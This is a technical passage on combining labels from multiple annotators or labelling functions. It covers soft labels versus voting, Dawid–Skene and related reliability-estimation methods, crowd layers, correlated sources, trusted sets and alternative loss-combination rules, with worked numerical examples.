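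Finally, the two studies scored predictions against different answers. Wei and colleagues used CIFAR-10's original labels, while Cheng and colleagues used the share of annotators who disagreed with the prediction. Suppose the original label is dog, but 60% of annotators see a cat and the rest see a dog. Predicting cat is wrong by the first method, but by the second it has an error of 0.4, compared with 0.6 for predicting dog. Cheng and colleagues' result is therefore about predicting what annotators say. Their method does not automatically favour soft labels, because the best prediction is still the annotators' most common answer.

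No study has varied the images, the model and the scoring one at a time, so we can't tell which matters most. The original CIFAR-10H paper, *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), instead fine-tuned networks already trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, using either human soft labels or hard labels. Cross-entropy against held-out human labels fell substantially, especially with the soft labels.

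### A ranking task that requires merging

The case for merging is stronger in some tasks other than classification. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (Cheng and Duchi, 2026) gives an example where separate losses cannot work, however much data there is. In it, a model has to rank k items, and each annotator compares two of them and names the better one.

Let p_ij be the probability that a randomly chosen comparison has item i beating item j. Cheng and Duchi define the correct ranking by giving item i the total

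sum over j of p_ij / (p_1j + … + p_kj)

Each term is the share of item j's losses that are to item i. Suppose A beats B in 98% of all comparisons made, B beats C in another 1%, and C beats A in the remaining 1%. All of B's losses are to A, all of C's are to B, and all of A's are to C, so each item has a total of 1 and the three tie.

Cheng and Duchi prove that, for three or more items, no convex loss on single comparisons is statistically consistent for this ranking. Almost all losses in ranking are convex when plotted against the scores. The proof starts from a tie like the one above:

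- Tiny changes to the probabilities can make any order of the three items the correct one. For a consistent loss, the set of best scores at the tie must therefore include scores compatible with every order.
- Because the loss is convex, any average of best scores is also best. It follows that giving all items equal scores must be best.
- The items tie however the probabilities are divided among the three results, so this remains true as the share of "A beats B" approaches 100%.
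- In the limit, equal scores minimise the loss for "A beats B" on its own. Training on that comparison alone could then stop without ranking A above B, so the loss is not consistent after all.

Merging the comparisons first solves the problem. Suppose there are m comparisons for an input, of which item i wins m_ij against item j, and let m_j be the number that item j loses. The composite target for item i is

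sum over j of m_ij / m_j

If any item has no losses, the program discards the set of comparisons for that input. Otherwise, it trains the model's scores on the composite target with squared error. Cheng and Duchi prove that this method is consistent when m is at least k, the number of comparisons needed for every item to lose at least once. Across the remaining sets, the average of m_ij/m_j equals the share in the definition, and minimizing squared error fits the model to the average of its targets.

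This composite target divides by the number of comparisons each item lost, so the effect of one comparison depends on all the others. No sum of separate losses can reproduce this. Suppose the target were instead a plain mean of lists, one per comparison, with 1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for the other items. With squared error, training on this mean has the same solution as training on each list separately, so the impossibility result applies to both. In the example, the mean is 0.97 for A, 0 for C and −0.97 for B, which is not a tie.

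The guarantee can require a lot of data. With three comparisons per input and the probabilities in the example, every item loses at least once in only about one set in 1,700. Even with 100 comparisons, the program would discard about 60% of the sets. The proof also assumes that every item sometimes loses, because an item that always wins would cause the program to discard every set.

The result also depends on how the correct ranking is defined. If the correct ranking were by wins minus losses, training with separate squared-error losses would find it. Cheng and Duchi report similar negative results for more elaborate versions of their definition. However, merging is necessary only because the desired ranking is not linear in the comparison frequencies.

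### Votes and a limited classifier

Cheng and Duchi also show that in classification, training on votes can lead to the right classes when training on separate labels does not, even with unlimited data. This can happen because a limited model may be able to represent the best decision rule but not the annotators' probabilities.

Suppose a logistic regression has one feature with the values 0, 1 and 2, each equally common, and that 99%, 55% and 55% of annotators answer yes for these values, respectively. The best rule is to answer yes every time, which the model can represent. But the model's log-odds must be linear in the feature, so it can't match all three percentages. Training on all the annotators' labels gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.73 and 0.46, so the model answers no for the value 2, even with more labels.

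When 25 annotators vote, the proportions become about 100%, 69% and 69%. Training then gives 0.93, 0.83 and 0.63, and all three predicted classes are right. With more annotators, all three proportions approach 100%, so a model that always answers yes can bring the loss close to zero.

Cheng and Duchi prove that training on separate labels can fail far more severely. For any standard convex loss for yes/no questions, they construct a distribution where a linear rule is optimal but this training gives a rule almost at right angles to it. Training on votes gives a rule that approaches the optimal one as the number of labels per item grows. This guarantee requires that the model can represent an optimal rule and that almost every input has a single most likely answer.

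With three or more classes, training on separate labels can fail even with Gaussian inputs. Changing the annotators' response curve on an arbitrarily small set of margins can make the learned rule wrong, while training on votes still recovers the right one in the limit. Cheng and Duchi simulated three classes with annotators who became much less reliable on clear cases than a logistic model predicts. They increased the number of labels per input from 1 to 1,024, once with 10,000 inputs and once with a fixed total of 640,000 labels. They report the predicted convergence.

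Cheng and Duchi also have a more general theorem that enough voting can make even a badly chosen loss consistent, but its guarantees for finite numbers of labels are weak. In one of their examples, training with a common loss, the truncated quadratic, brings the average loss to within r of its minimum. With single labels, the error rate is then within √r of the best possible rate. With votes over m labels per item, it is within 16r + 10.9/√m. The second bound can be smaller only if each item has more than about 480,000 labels. Cheng and Duchi call these bounds conservative, so votes may well help with far fewer labels, but the theorem doesn't show how many are needed.

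### What the two papers imply together

Both papers support keeping all the labels, or their mean, if the model can represent how annotators answer or if its probabilities matter. They support voting if only the predicted class matters, each item has many labels and the model is too limited to represent the annotators' probabilities. A large network needs voting less than a linear rule does, because with enough data it could learn 0.99, 0.55 and 0.55 in the example above.

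If a developer can buy a fixed total of labels and has plenty of inputs, one label per input is at least as good as several in the first paper's model with Gaussian inputs and yes/no questions. When training uses all labels and the model is correct, the variance depends only on the total, not on m, the number of labels per input. With the same total, the variance grows as √m when training uses votes, and roughly as m when training uses all labels and the model is wrong. Buying several labels per input is worthwhile if inputs are scarce, or if single labels would lead a limited model to the wrong classes, as in the second paper.

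A developer who stores the individual labels can postpone the choice. They can compute the majority votes later, train one model on the votes and another on the mean labels, and use the first for classes and the second for probabilities if that works better on held-out data. A developer who stores only the votes cannot train the second model or check predicted probabilities against the annotators' labels.

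## Estimating how reliable each target is

The mean and the majority vote give every source the same weight, which wastes information if some sources are much better than others. Suppose three sources answer a yes/no question with 1, 0 and 0. The first is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time. All three err independently, and yes and no are equally common. If the true answer is yes, the chance of getting these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If it is no, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. Yes is four times as likely as no, so the best composite target is 0.8. The mean of the answers is 0.33, and the majority vote is 0.

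Each source multiplies the odds of its own answer by the ratio of its accuracy to its error rate. This ratio is 9 for the first source and 1.5 for each of the others, so it would take six independent sources with 60% accuracy to outweigh the first. But developers rarely know the accuracies this calculation requires.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene's method for patient records describes each source by a confusion table, which gives the probability of each possible label from that source for each true class. This is more informative than a single accuracy figure. Suppose a diagnostic test is positive for 95% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 0.95/0.30, or about 3, but a negative result divides them by 0.70/0.05, or 14, so a negative result is much stronger evidence.

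Nobody knows the tables or the true labels at the start, but knowing either would make it easy to estimate the other. The algorithm alternates between the two. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a review of the field, give the formulas behind these steps:

1. Give each item a provisional probability for every class, usually the share of votes that the class received.
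2. Fill in each source's table by working out how often it chose each label for each true class. An item with a probability of 0.8 for yes counts as 0.8 of a yes item and 0.2 of a no item.
3. Average the probabilities over all items to estimate how common each class is.
4. Recompute the probabilities for each item. The new probability of class k is proportional to d(k) · A_1(k) · … · A_M(k), where d(k) is the frequency of the class and A_m(k) is the probability, from source m's table, of the label it gave if the true class is k.
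5. Repeat from step 2 until the numbers stop changing.

The probabilities from step 4, called the posterior, become the composite target. The procedure is an example of expectation-maximisation (EM). No round makes the observed labels less likely under the model, but the algorithm can stop at a local optimum, so the starting values matter.

A simpler version of the model gives each source one accuracy. For the three sources above, the first round starts from vote shares and estimates the accuracies as 72%, 70% and 70%. With enough items, later rounds slowly move these estimates towards 90%, 60% and 60%, and the composite for the answers 1, 0 and 0 ends at 0.8.

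### How agreement reveals accuracy

The algorithm needs no true labels because better sources agree with the others more often. A source's edge is its accuracy minus its error rate, and the three edges here are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. For two independent sources answering yes/no questions, the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree equals the product of their edges. That product is 0.16 for the first source paired with either of the others, and 0.04 for the two weaker ones.

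A developer can observe these three products and calculate the edges from them. Multiplying the two products that involve the first source and dividing by the third gives 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which is the square of the first source's edge. The positive square root is 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. Two sources would give only one product, and many pairs of accuracies would fit it. Even with three sources, edges of −0.8, −0.2 and −0.2 fit the observations equally well, which would mean that every source is usually wrong. Most methods exclude this solution by assuming that sources are usually right.

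Ibrahim and colleagues compare how often merged labels are wrong on three datasets from Amazon Mechanical Turk. TREC asks whether a document is relevant to a search, BlueBirds is the set of bird photographs described earlier, and RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another. These are the error rates in per cent:

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best method tested | Worst method tested |
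|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 34.85 | 30.02 | 29.23 | 51.95 |
| BlueBirds | 21.29 | 12.03 | 8.33 | 27.77 |
| RTE | 10.31 | 7.25 | 7.12 | 49.12 |

Dawid–Skene made fewer errors than the vote on all three. But some other methods that estimate reliability did far worse than the vote, and one did no better than chance on RTE. That method assumes every annotator has labelled every item, but about 94% of the possible labels in RTE are missing.

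The Dawid–Skene model also assumes that each item has one true label, so it treats all disagreement as error. If ten sources with 80% accuracy split 6 to 4, the composite label gives the majority answer a probability of 0.94, whereas averaging the sources' labels gives 0.6. The higher probability is appropriate if the question has a definite answer, but not if the split reflects a real difference of opinion.

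### GLAD, STAPLE and Snorkel

GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, extends the version with one accuracy per source by adding the difficulty of each item. A source of ability α labels an item of easiness β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

A source with an ability of 2.2 is right 90% of the time on easy items (β = 1) but only 61% of the time on hard ones (β = 0.2). A mistake on a hard item therefore lowers the estimate of a source's ability less than a mistake on an easy one.

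STAPLE, mentioned in the section on segmentation, treats each pixel as an item with two classes. *Improved Estimation of Cardiac Function Parameters* used it to merge several programs' outlines of the heart's left ventricle. The paper explains that STAPLE jointly estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to the object and the reliability of each mask, meaning the share of the object that the mask marks and the share of the background that it leaves blank. STAPLE can also use prior information about where the object is likely to be and favour solutions in which neighbouring pixels have the same label. *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* applied a threshold of 0.95 to STAPLE's probabilities, so its final masks are hard labels, which discard the uncertainty that STAPLE estimated.

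Programmatic weak supervision replaces annotators with labelling functions, such as keyword rules, which can abstain on some items. Snorkel, a widely used system that Ratner and colleagues described in 2017, fits a label model to the functions' outputs. Like Dawid and Skene's algorithm, the label model estimates each function's accuracy from its agreement with the others, and it can also estimate correlations between functions. It then combines the outputs into one soft label per item. The developer trains the final classifier on these soft labels, so Snorkel is a form of composite-target training.

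The approach is still in use. *SALUS* (2026) applies it to benchmarks that test whether a program can turn a question into a database query. Its labelling functions check for signs that a reference answer is wrong, and a label model combines their outputs into a probability. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) generates labelling functions automatically and uses Snorkel to combine their outputs.

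It is less clear that estimating reliability improves the final classifier. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) cites benchmark results in which most methods of combining rules did not significantly outperform a majority vote once the classifier had been trained. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) made majority vote the default in its benchmark for the same reason, and found that two more elaborate training methods did not consistently improve on it. These findings are compatible with the crowdsourcing results above, which measure errors in the merged labels. A classifier can correct some wrong labels by learning from similar items, so cleaner labels may make little difference to it. Lang and colleagues also point out that a rule's errors are not random. A rule that labels every review containing "incredible"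 as positive makes the same mistake on every sarcastic review with that word, and the usual models of label noise do not describe such errors.

### Estimating the classifier and the labels together

The methods so far merge the labels without looking at the inputs. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, instead estimated the classifier and the sources' reliabilities together. Let p be the classifier's probability of yes for one item. Let a be the probability of all the observed labels if the true answer is yes, and b their probability if it is no. The true answer is unknown, so the model sums over both possibilities, and the loss for the item is

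loss = −log(a · p + b · (1 − p))

This is the joint likelihood with the true label summed out, written as a loss. Its slope with respect to p is

−(a − b) / (a · p + b · (1 − p))

Now let μ be the posterior probability of yes, given the labels and the classifier's own prediction:

μ = a · p / (a · p + b · (1 − p))

Rewriting the slope in terms of μ gives

(p − μ) / (p(1 − p))

This is the slope of cross-entropy on a soft label of μ. Each gradient step on the joint likelihood therefore changes the classifier in the same way as a step on the composite target μ, but μ depends partly on the classifier's own prediction, p. For the answers 1, 0 and 0, μ is 0.5 when p is 0.2, 0.8 when p is 0.5, and 0.97 when p is 0.9.

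Because the composite changes with the prediction, training on it can give a different result from training on a fixed composite. Suppose the network can fit one item separately from the others. A fixed target of 0.8 then leads to a prediction of 0.8. Under the joint likelihood, each recalculation multiplies the target's odds by four, so the target rises from 0.80 to 0.94 to 0.98 and the prediction approaches 1. A classifier that must treat similar items alike does not have this problem, because the other items' labels constrain the prediction. The risk is greatest for large networks that can memorise individual examples.

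Raykar and colleagues use EM, alternating between computing μ for every item and fitting a logistic regression to those soft labels. They tested it on 2,115 regions of breast X-rays with biopsy results and simulated radiologists. They measured the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the classifier scores a random cancerous region above a random harmless one. It was 0.905 with joint estimation and 0.884 when they merged the labels before training the classifier. The simulated radiologists followed the model's assumptions, which favours both methods. In a test with four real radiologists and only 75 lesions, joint estimation reached 0.879 and training on the majority vote reached 0.828.

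In *Deep Learning from Crowds*, Rodrigues and Pereira (2017) found that when training deep networks with EM, recomputing the targets once per pass through the data was usually a good compromise, though the best schedule varied between datasets. Recomputing them after every small batch may leave too little evidence about each annotator, and waiting until the network has finished training makes every round take a lot of computation.

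### Separate losses with noise channels

Reliability estimates also work with separate losses. Rodrigues and Pereira place a "crowd layer" on top of a shared classifier. For each source, the layer has a noise channel that converts the classifier's prediction into a prediction of that source's label. The training loss is the sum of the cross-entropy losses for each source's label. After training, the developer removes the channels and keeps the classifier.

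Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, use confusion tables as the channels. For source r, let u_r be the probability of the label it gave if the true answer is yes, and v_r the probability if it is no. With three sources, the separate losses add up to

−log(u_1 · p + v_1 · (1 − p)) − log(u_2 · p + v_2 · (1 − p)) − log(u_3 · p + v_3 · (1 − p))

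while the joint loss is

−log(u_1 · u_2 · u_3 · p + v_1 · v_2 · v_3 · (1 − p))

The joint loss and the separate losses agree only when p is 0 or 1. The joint loss assumes that the sources err independently given the true label. Tanno and colleagues derive the separate losses by assuming that the sources are independent given the image, as if each had labelled its own random draw of the true label.

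When p is 0.5, applying the same calculation to each source alone gives posteriors of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 for the answers 1, 0 and 0. The separate losses average the sources' evidence, so they have the same gradient as three cross-entropy losses on the mean posterior, 0.57. The joint loss multiplies the evidence and has the gradient of one cross-entropy loss on 0.8. The slope at p = 0.5 is −0.8 for the separate losses and −1.2 for the joint loss. If a network could fit this item separately from the others, it would predict 0.92 with the separate losses and 1 with the joint loss.

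### How channels and the classifier can trade errors

Separate channel losses have a serious weakness: they depend only on the combination of channel and classifier, so an error in one can cancel an error in the other. In *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels*, Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023) show this using a source's confusion table A and the classifier's list of class probabilities f. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing A by AQ and f by Q⁻¹f leaves the product Af, which gives the source's predicted label probabilities, unchanged.

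For example, suppose every image is clear and the sources are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. In the correct solution, the classifier is certain about every image and the channels have those accuracies. But a classifier that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on every image, with channel accuracies of 100%, 62.5% and 62.5%, predicts the same label probabilities for each source. The sum of separate losses is therefore the same for both solutions. The joint likelihood differs because it also depends on how often the sources agree, and the first source agrees with each of the others on 58% of images in the correct solution and 62.5% in the other.

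Developers have several ways to exclude the wrong solutions. Rodrigues and Pereira initialize every channel to pass the prediction through unchanged, and advise against giving the channels more parameters than necessary. Tanno and colleagues penalize the sum of each confusion table's diagonal entries, which are the probabilities of correct labels. The penalty pushes training toward the lowest source accuracies that still explain the data. In the example, this selects the correct solution, because its channels have the lower accuracies. Tanno and colleagues prove that the penalty recovers the true tables if the model fits the sources' label probabilities exactly and the largest entry in each row of the average table is on the diagonal.

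The penalty can produce wrong reliability estimates when inputs are ambiguous. Suppose a source reports biopsy results perfectly, but nobody can predict those results from the images with more than 90% confidence. The penalty then favours a solution in which the classifier is certain and the source is wrong 10% of the time.

Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu show that the separate losses can recover the channels and the classifier without a penalty if two conditions nearly hold. Each class needs some inputs that almost certainly belong to it, and a source that reliably tells it apart from the other classes. They also propose a penalty that pushes the classifier's predictions for different inputs further apart. With enough data, this penalty removes the need for such sources.

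The Ibrahim review includes a comparison of six methods that train the classifier and estimate the sources' reliabilities together. The crowd layer's accuracy was 87.4% on CIFAR-10N and 61.4% on ImageNet-15N, a harder set of crowdsourced labels. Tanno and colleagues' method scored 86.6% and 68.4%, so its penalty helped only on ImageNet-15N. COINNet did best, with 92.1% and 93.7%. It allows a source's error rates to change on occasional items, so its higher accuracy suggests that fixed confusion tables are too simple for real annotators, although the figures come from the paper that introduced COINNet.

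### Losses over Labels

Sam and Kolter argue that developers should build losses directly from labelling functions instead of merging the functions' outputs. Separate cross-entropy losses alone are equivalent to a soft majority vote, so their method, Losses over Labels, also uses information that a merged label cannot contain: which words each rule checks. If a rule labels reviews containing "delicious" as positive, the word's presence should make the model's prediction more positive. The method adds a penalty if the prediction responds too weakly to these words.

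They compared it with methods that merge the labels, using five text datasets from a benchmark called WRENCH. These are the accuracies in per cent for four of them:

| Dataset | Majority vote | Snorkel | Best rival | Separate losses only | Losses over Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 82.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| IMDB | 80.8 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 80.8 | 81.8 |
| Yelp | 77.1 | 77.7 | 81.0 | 74.8 | 75.9 |
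| YouTube | 92.9 | 91.0 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 94.2 |

With the word penalty, the method beat every other method on AG News and YouTube, but on Yelp it was five points behind the best one, a label model that estimates accuracies from groups of three sources. Removing the penalty lowered its scores on four of the five datasets and put it just behind Snorkel on AG News. On the fifth, ChemProt, removing the penalty raised accuracy slightly, from 52.9% to 53.2%.

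The advantage was larger with only 100 unlabelled training examples. On AG News, Losses over Labels reached 63.2% and Snorkel reached 54.7%. This is plausible because a model with few examples has little chance to learn which words matter, and the penalty supplies that information. The comparison therefore shows the value of knowing how the rules work, but not that separate losses are better than a merged label.

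Reliability weights made a much larger difference on one task in a second experiment, where the sources were image classifiers that detect attributes such as colour. When telling raccoons from rats, Losses over Labels reached 77.9% accuracy with equal weights and 96.4% with weights from Snorkel, while ordinary Snorkel reached 94.9%. On two other pairs of animals, Snorkel did best and the weights changed the accuracy of Losses over Labels by less than two points.

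### Correlated errors

Most of these methods assume that sources err independently given the true label. Suppose the two sources with 60% accuracy are copies of each other. The second copy adds no information, so the odds of yes are 9/1.5, or 6 to 1, and the right composite is 0.857 instead of 0.8. If the developer knows the accuracies, the error from wrongly assuming independence is small.

The result is much worse if the developer estimates the accuracies from agreement. The copies agree on every item, so the product of their edges appears to be 1. The earlier calculation then gives the first source a squared edge of 0.16 × 0.16 / 1, so its estimated edge is 0.16 and its estimated accuracy is 58%, while the copies appear perfect. For the answers 1, 0 and 0, the composite becomes 0, although the best source answered 1 and is probably right. More unlabelled data will not correct this, because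 the wrong accuracies fit the observed labels perfectly. A larger group of sources that make the same mistakes can distort the estimates in the same way, even when several good sources are present.

Targets are rarely exact copies of each other, but they are often partly dependent. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that their radiologists' labels are correlated, because almost all of the radiologists recognise an advanced cancer. Ibrahim and colleagues' review cites annotators with similar training and sensors that are close together. Labelling functions may also be dependent because they look for words that usually occur together.

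The review describes a method that groups sources whose labels are strongly correlated, merges the labels within each group, and then merges the results across groups, treating each group as one source. In a simulation with 80 annotators in four groups, this improved both majority voting and the Dawid–Skene algorithm. The method still has to distinguish sources that agree because they are accurate from sources that agree because they share errors, and labels alone may not be enough to do this.

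Separate channel losses are less vulnerable to dependence between sources. Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu show that these losses do not require independent sources, even though researchers often derive them from that assumption. Each loss depends only on the probability that one source gives a particular label to an input, and that probability is the same whether or not another source copies it. A copied source counts twice, which affects the result when data is limited. With unlimited data, the correct channels and classifier still minimise every term, provided something prevents errors in the channels from offsetting errors in the classifier. The drawback is that separate losses do not use the information in the sources' agreement.

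### What a small trusted set can repair

A developer can check each source directly against a trusted set, which is a small number of items with labels the developer believes are correct. With 100 trusted items, the standard error of an estimated accuracy is about 3 percentage points for a source that is right 90% of the time and 5 points for one that is right 60% of the time. That is enough to distinguish 90% from 60%, but not 65% from 60%. A few trusted labels also rule out the solution in which every source is usually wrong.

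Some developers estimate reliability from the trusted set instead of from agreement. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) fits a simple label model to a small set of human labels, then applies it to a much larger dataset. The model still assumes that the labelling functions are independent, so it would give 0.8 instead of 0.857 in the example with copies. Others use the trusted set only as a starting point. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) merges labels from two language models with the Dawid–Skene algorithm. It takes the initial confusion tables from 400 human labels and favours tables in which the models are usually right. With only two sources, agreement gives little evidence of which one is better, so the result depends heavily on these choices.

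Adding trusted items to the EM algorithm does not guarantee a good solution either. Suppose there are 100 trusted items and 10,000 others, and two of the three sources are copies with 60% accuracy. The copies are wrong on about 40 trusted items, but if the algorithm treats their labels as correct on all the other items, it estimates their accuracy at 99.6%. This estimate fits the data far better than the true accuracies do, because high accuracy is the only way to account for the copies' constant agreement within the model. The developer can avoid the problem by estimating the accuracies from the trusted items alone and keeping those estimates fixed.

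The developer can also use the trusted set to detect the copies. Two independent sources with 60% accuracy should agree on 52% of yes/no items, but the copies agree on all of them. A developer who knows this can get the correct composite by treating the pair as one source. Partial dependence is harder to measure. Twenty sources form 190 pairs, and 100 trusted items cannot give precise estimates for all of them. They are also too few for full confusion tables. With ten equally common classes, there are only ten examples per class, which is not enough to estimate how often a source confuses one particular class with another. A trusted set also cannot reveal errors on kinds of items it does not contain.

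A developer can also train the classifier directly on the trusted labels. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work in which training on as few as 50 correct labels matched or beat some weak supervision methods on many benchmark datasets. They repeated the comparison with more correct labels and found that fewer than 200 were enough to match weak supervision on four of six older datasets. But two new datasets, with 31 and 77 classes, required more than 1,000. On a set of contract clauses, where a law student had written the labelling functions, 200 correct labels were not enough. The best results on that set came from training on the weak labels first and then on the correct ones.

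## Combining the separate losses other than by averaging

A developer can weight each source by its reliability, estimated from its record over many items. If the losses are kept separate, the developer can also weight each target by how well the model's current prediction fits it.

When a rule combines the losses l_1 to l_N into one number, the gradient of the combined loss is a weighted sum of the separate gradients. The weight on the gradient of l_n is the rate at which the combined loss rises as l_n rises. For the plain average, this weight is always 1/N, which is why a composite target can replace separate losses under cross-entropy. The other rules below have weights that change as the prediction changes, so in general no target fixed before training gives the same gradients throughout.

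| Rule | Combined loss | Weight of each target | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of all losses | 1/N | errors in the targets cancel out |
| Trimmed mean | average of the N − k smallest losses | 1/(N − k) if kept, otherwise 0 | at most k targets are bad, and the model fits those worst |
| Minimum | smallest loss | 1 for the closest target, otherwise 0 | matching any one target is enough |
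| Log-sum | −log(e^(−l_1) + … + e^(−l_N)) | e^(−l_n) divided by the sum of these terms | only the total probability of the targets matters |
| Maximum | largest loss | 1 for the worst-fitted target, otherwise 0 | every target is valid, and the model must not do badly on any |

If the losses are cross-entropies on different hard labels, e^(−l_n) is the probability the model gives to target n. The log-sum rule then maximises the total probability of all the targets, which statisticians call the marginal likelihood. Multiplying every loss by β inside the exponentials and dividing the logarithm by β gives a family of rules. The weights are nearly equal when β is close to 0, and the rule approaches the smallest loss as β grows.

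### One item with a bad target

Suppose three sources give a measurement as 0.8 and a fourth gives it as 0.0. The loss is squared error, and the model can fit this item separately from other items. The last column shows the result if the fourth source gives −10 instead.

| Rule | Prediction | Prediction if the fourth target is −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | −1.90 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one loss | 0.80 | 0.80 |
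| Minimum | 0.80 or 0.00 | 0.80 or −10 |
| Log-sum | 0.65 | about 0.80 or −10 |
| Maximum | 0.40 | −4.60 |

Suppose three sources give a target of 0.8 and a fourth gives 0.0. When the prediction is above 0.4, the trimmed mean drops the 0.0 and training moves the prediction to 0.8. Below 0.4, it drops one of the 0.8s, but the remaining three targets average 0.53, so training still raises the prediction past 0.4. The minimum rule moves the prediction to whichever target value is closer at the start. The maximum rule settles at 0.4, halfway between the extremes, however many sources agree on 0.8, so the single bad target shifts the prediction twice as far from 0.8 as it does under the mean.

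The log-sum result depends on the scale of the losses. If the developer multiplies all the losses by 10, the rule has two solutions, close to 0.8 and 0.0, instead of one at 0.65. Rescaling does not change the solutions of the other four rules.

### How trimming fails

Trimming drops the targets farthest from the model's current prediction, and one of those may be the only correct target. If the three sources that gave 0.8 share a fault and the true value is 0.0, trimming has an error of 0.8, while the mean has an error of 0.6. Trimming also fails if it drops too few targets. With two targets of 0.8 and two of 0.0, dropping one loss leads to 0.53 or 0.27, depending on the starting point.

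Trimming the larger loss can reinforce a model's mistake during training. Suppose one radiologist marks an X-ray as cancer and another marks it as harmless. The model gives cancer a probability of 0.1 because most similar images were harmless, so the cancer label has the larger loss. The rule drops that label, and training on the other one lowers the probability further, so the rule will drop the same label on the next pass. If the first radiologist was right, the model never learns from the correct label.

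Trimming can also discard the proportions of votes. Suppose the votes are 1, 1 and 0 and the loss is cross-entropy. When the prediction is above 0.5, dropping the largest loss removes the 0, and training pushes the prediction to 1, as it would with the majority vote as the label. When the prediction is below 0.5, trimming removes one of the 1s instead, so the prediction rises towards 0.5 and the gradient shrinks as it gets closer.

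In language-model training, developers have trimmed whole examples instead of single targets. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites 2020 work by Kang and Hashimoto that removes high-loss examples to limit the effect of noisy reference texts. It also describes removing low-loss examples to encourage more varied outputs. A high loss may mean that an example is wrong or that the model has not learned it yet, and the loss alone is not enough to tell which.

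### Several correct answers

The minimum and log-sum rules make most sense when the targets disagree because a question has several correct answers. *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces* (Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which a network predicts two bits independently, and both 01 and 10 are correct. Averaged cross-entropy is lowest when each bit has a probability of one half of being 1. The network then produces 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often, so half its outputs are wrong.

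The minimum rule trains on whichever answer is currently closer, so it settles on 01 or 10. Nandwani and colleagues say the log-sum rule has the same problem as averaging, but in this example one half is an unstable equilibrium, where the two correct answers have a total probability of 0.50. If the first bit's probability of being 1 moves to 0.6 and the second's to 0.4, the total rises to 0.52, and training continues in that direction until the network is certain of 10. The network stays at one half only if both bits start with exactly the same probability.

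They tested the rules on three puzzles: placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, Sudoku, and Futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs between cells. A Sudoku network that solved 96% of puzzles with one solution solved fewer than 25% of those with several. These are the percentages solved among test puzzles with several solutions, averaged over three training runs, where any valid solution counts:

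| Training | Queens | Futoshiki | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the losses on all stored solutions | 55.3 | 15.0 | 9.1 |
| One random solution per puzzle, kept throughout | 61.1 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| Only puzzles with a single solution | 66.9 | 19.1 | 66.4 |
| Log-sum | 75.8 | 69.3 | 76.6 |
| Minimum | 77.2 | 70.4 | 76.9 |
| Learned selection | 79.7 | 71.6 | 81.7 |

Adding up the losses did worse than discarding every training puzzle with more than one solution. The sum gives extra weight to puzzles with many solutions, but this is not the main cause of the poor results. Keeping one random solution per puzzle removes the extra weight and still did about as badly on Futoshiki and Sudoku.

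The minimum rule can get stuck, because it chooses a target for each item without considering the others. In another of their examples, a logistic regression has one feature, x. Five examples at x = 1 and one at x = −2 must be labelled 1, and four at x = −1 may be labelled either 0 or 1. Always answering 1 is correct. But if the model starts by answering 1 only when x is positive, the minimum rule keeps choosing 0 for the four flexible examples, and the model ends up wrong at x = −2. The log-sum rule avoids this because the probabilities of 0 and 1 always sum to 1, so the flexible examples contribute no gradient.

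The paper's remedy, "Learned selection" in the table, is a second network that chooses which solution to train on. This network is rewarded for choosing solutions close to the current prediction, but it can still try others. Learned selection beat the minimum rule on all three puzzles, although it also had a separate pre-training stage.

### Why language models are different

The puzzle networks fill in all the cells at once, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it can make the second bit depend on the first. Averaged cross-entropy then teaches it to write 01 half the time and 10 half the time. Both answers are correct, so there is much less reason to avoid averaging.

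Ni and colleagues, whose models collected their own correct programs for maths problems, compared the rules on a model with 125 million parameters. These are the percentages of school maths problems it solved:

| Training | One attempt | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program only | 7.4 | 22.7 |
| Log-sum | 6.9 | 23.7 |
| Intermediate rule, β = 0.25 | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| Sum of the losses | 7.6 | 32.3 |

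The ranking is nearly the reverse of the one for puzzles. If the model gives one correct program a probability of 0.09 and another 0.01, the log-sum rule gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the favoured program gains more probability and its weight grows further. When the researchers also trained on correct beginnings of programs, the log-sum rule's success rate within 100 attempts fell to 18.7%, below training on the reference alone, while the sum's rose to 35.0%. Part of the gap may come from the data, because the model trained on the sum also found more programs, an average of 1.76 per problem (including the reference) compared with 1.48. The experiment dates from 2022, and the model is tiny by current standards. The sum also hardly improved the first attempt and mainly made the outputs more varied.

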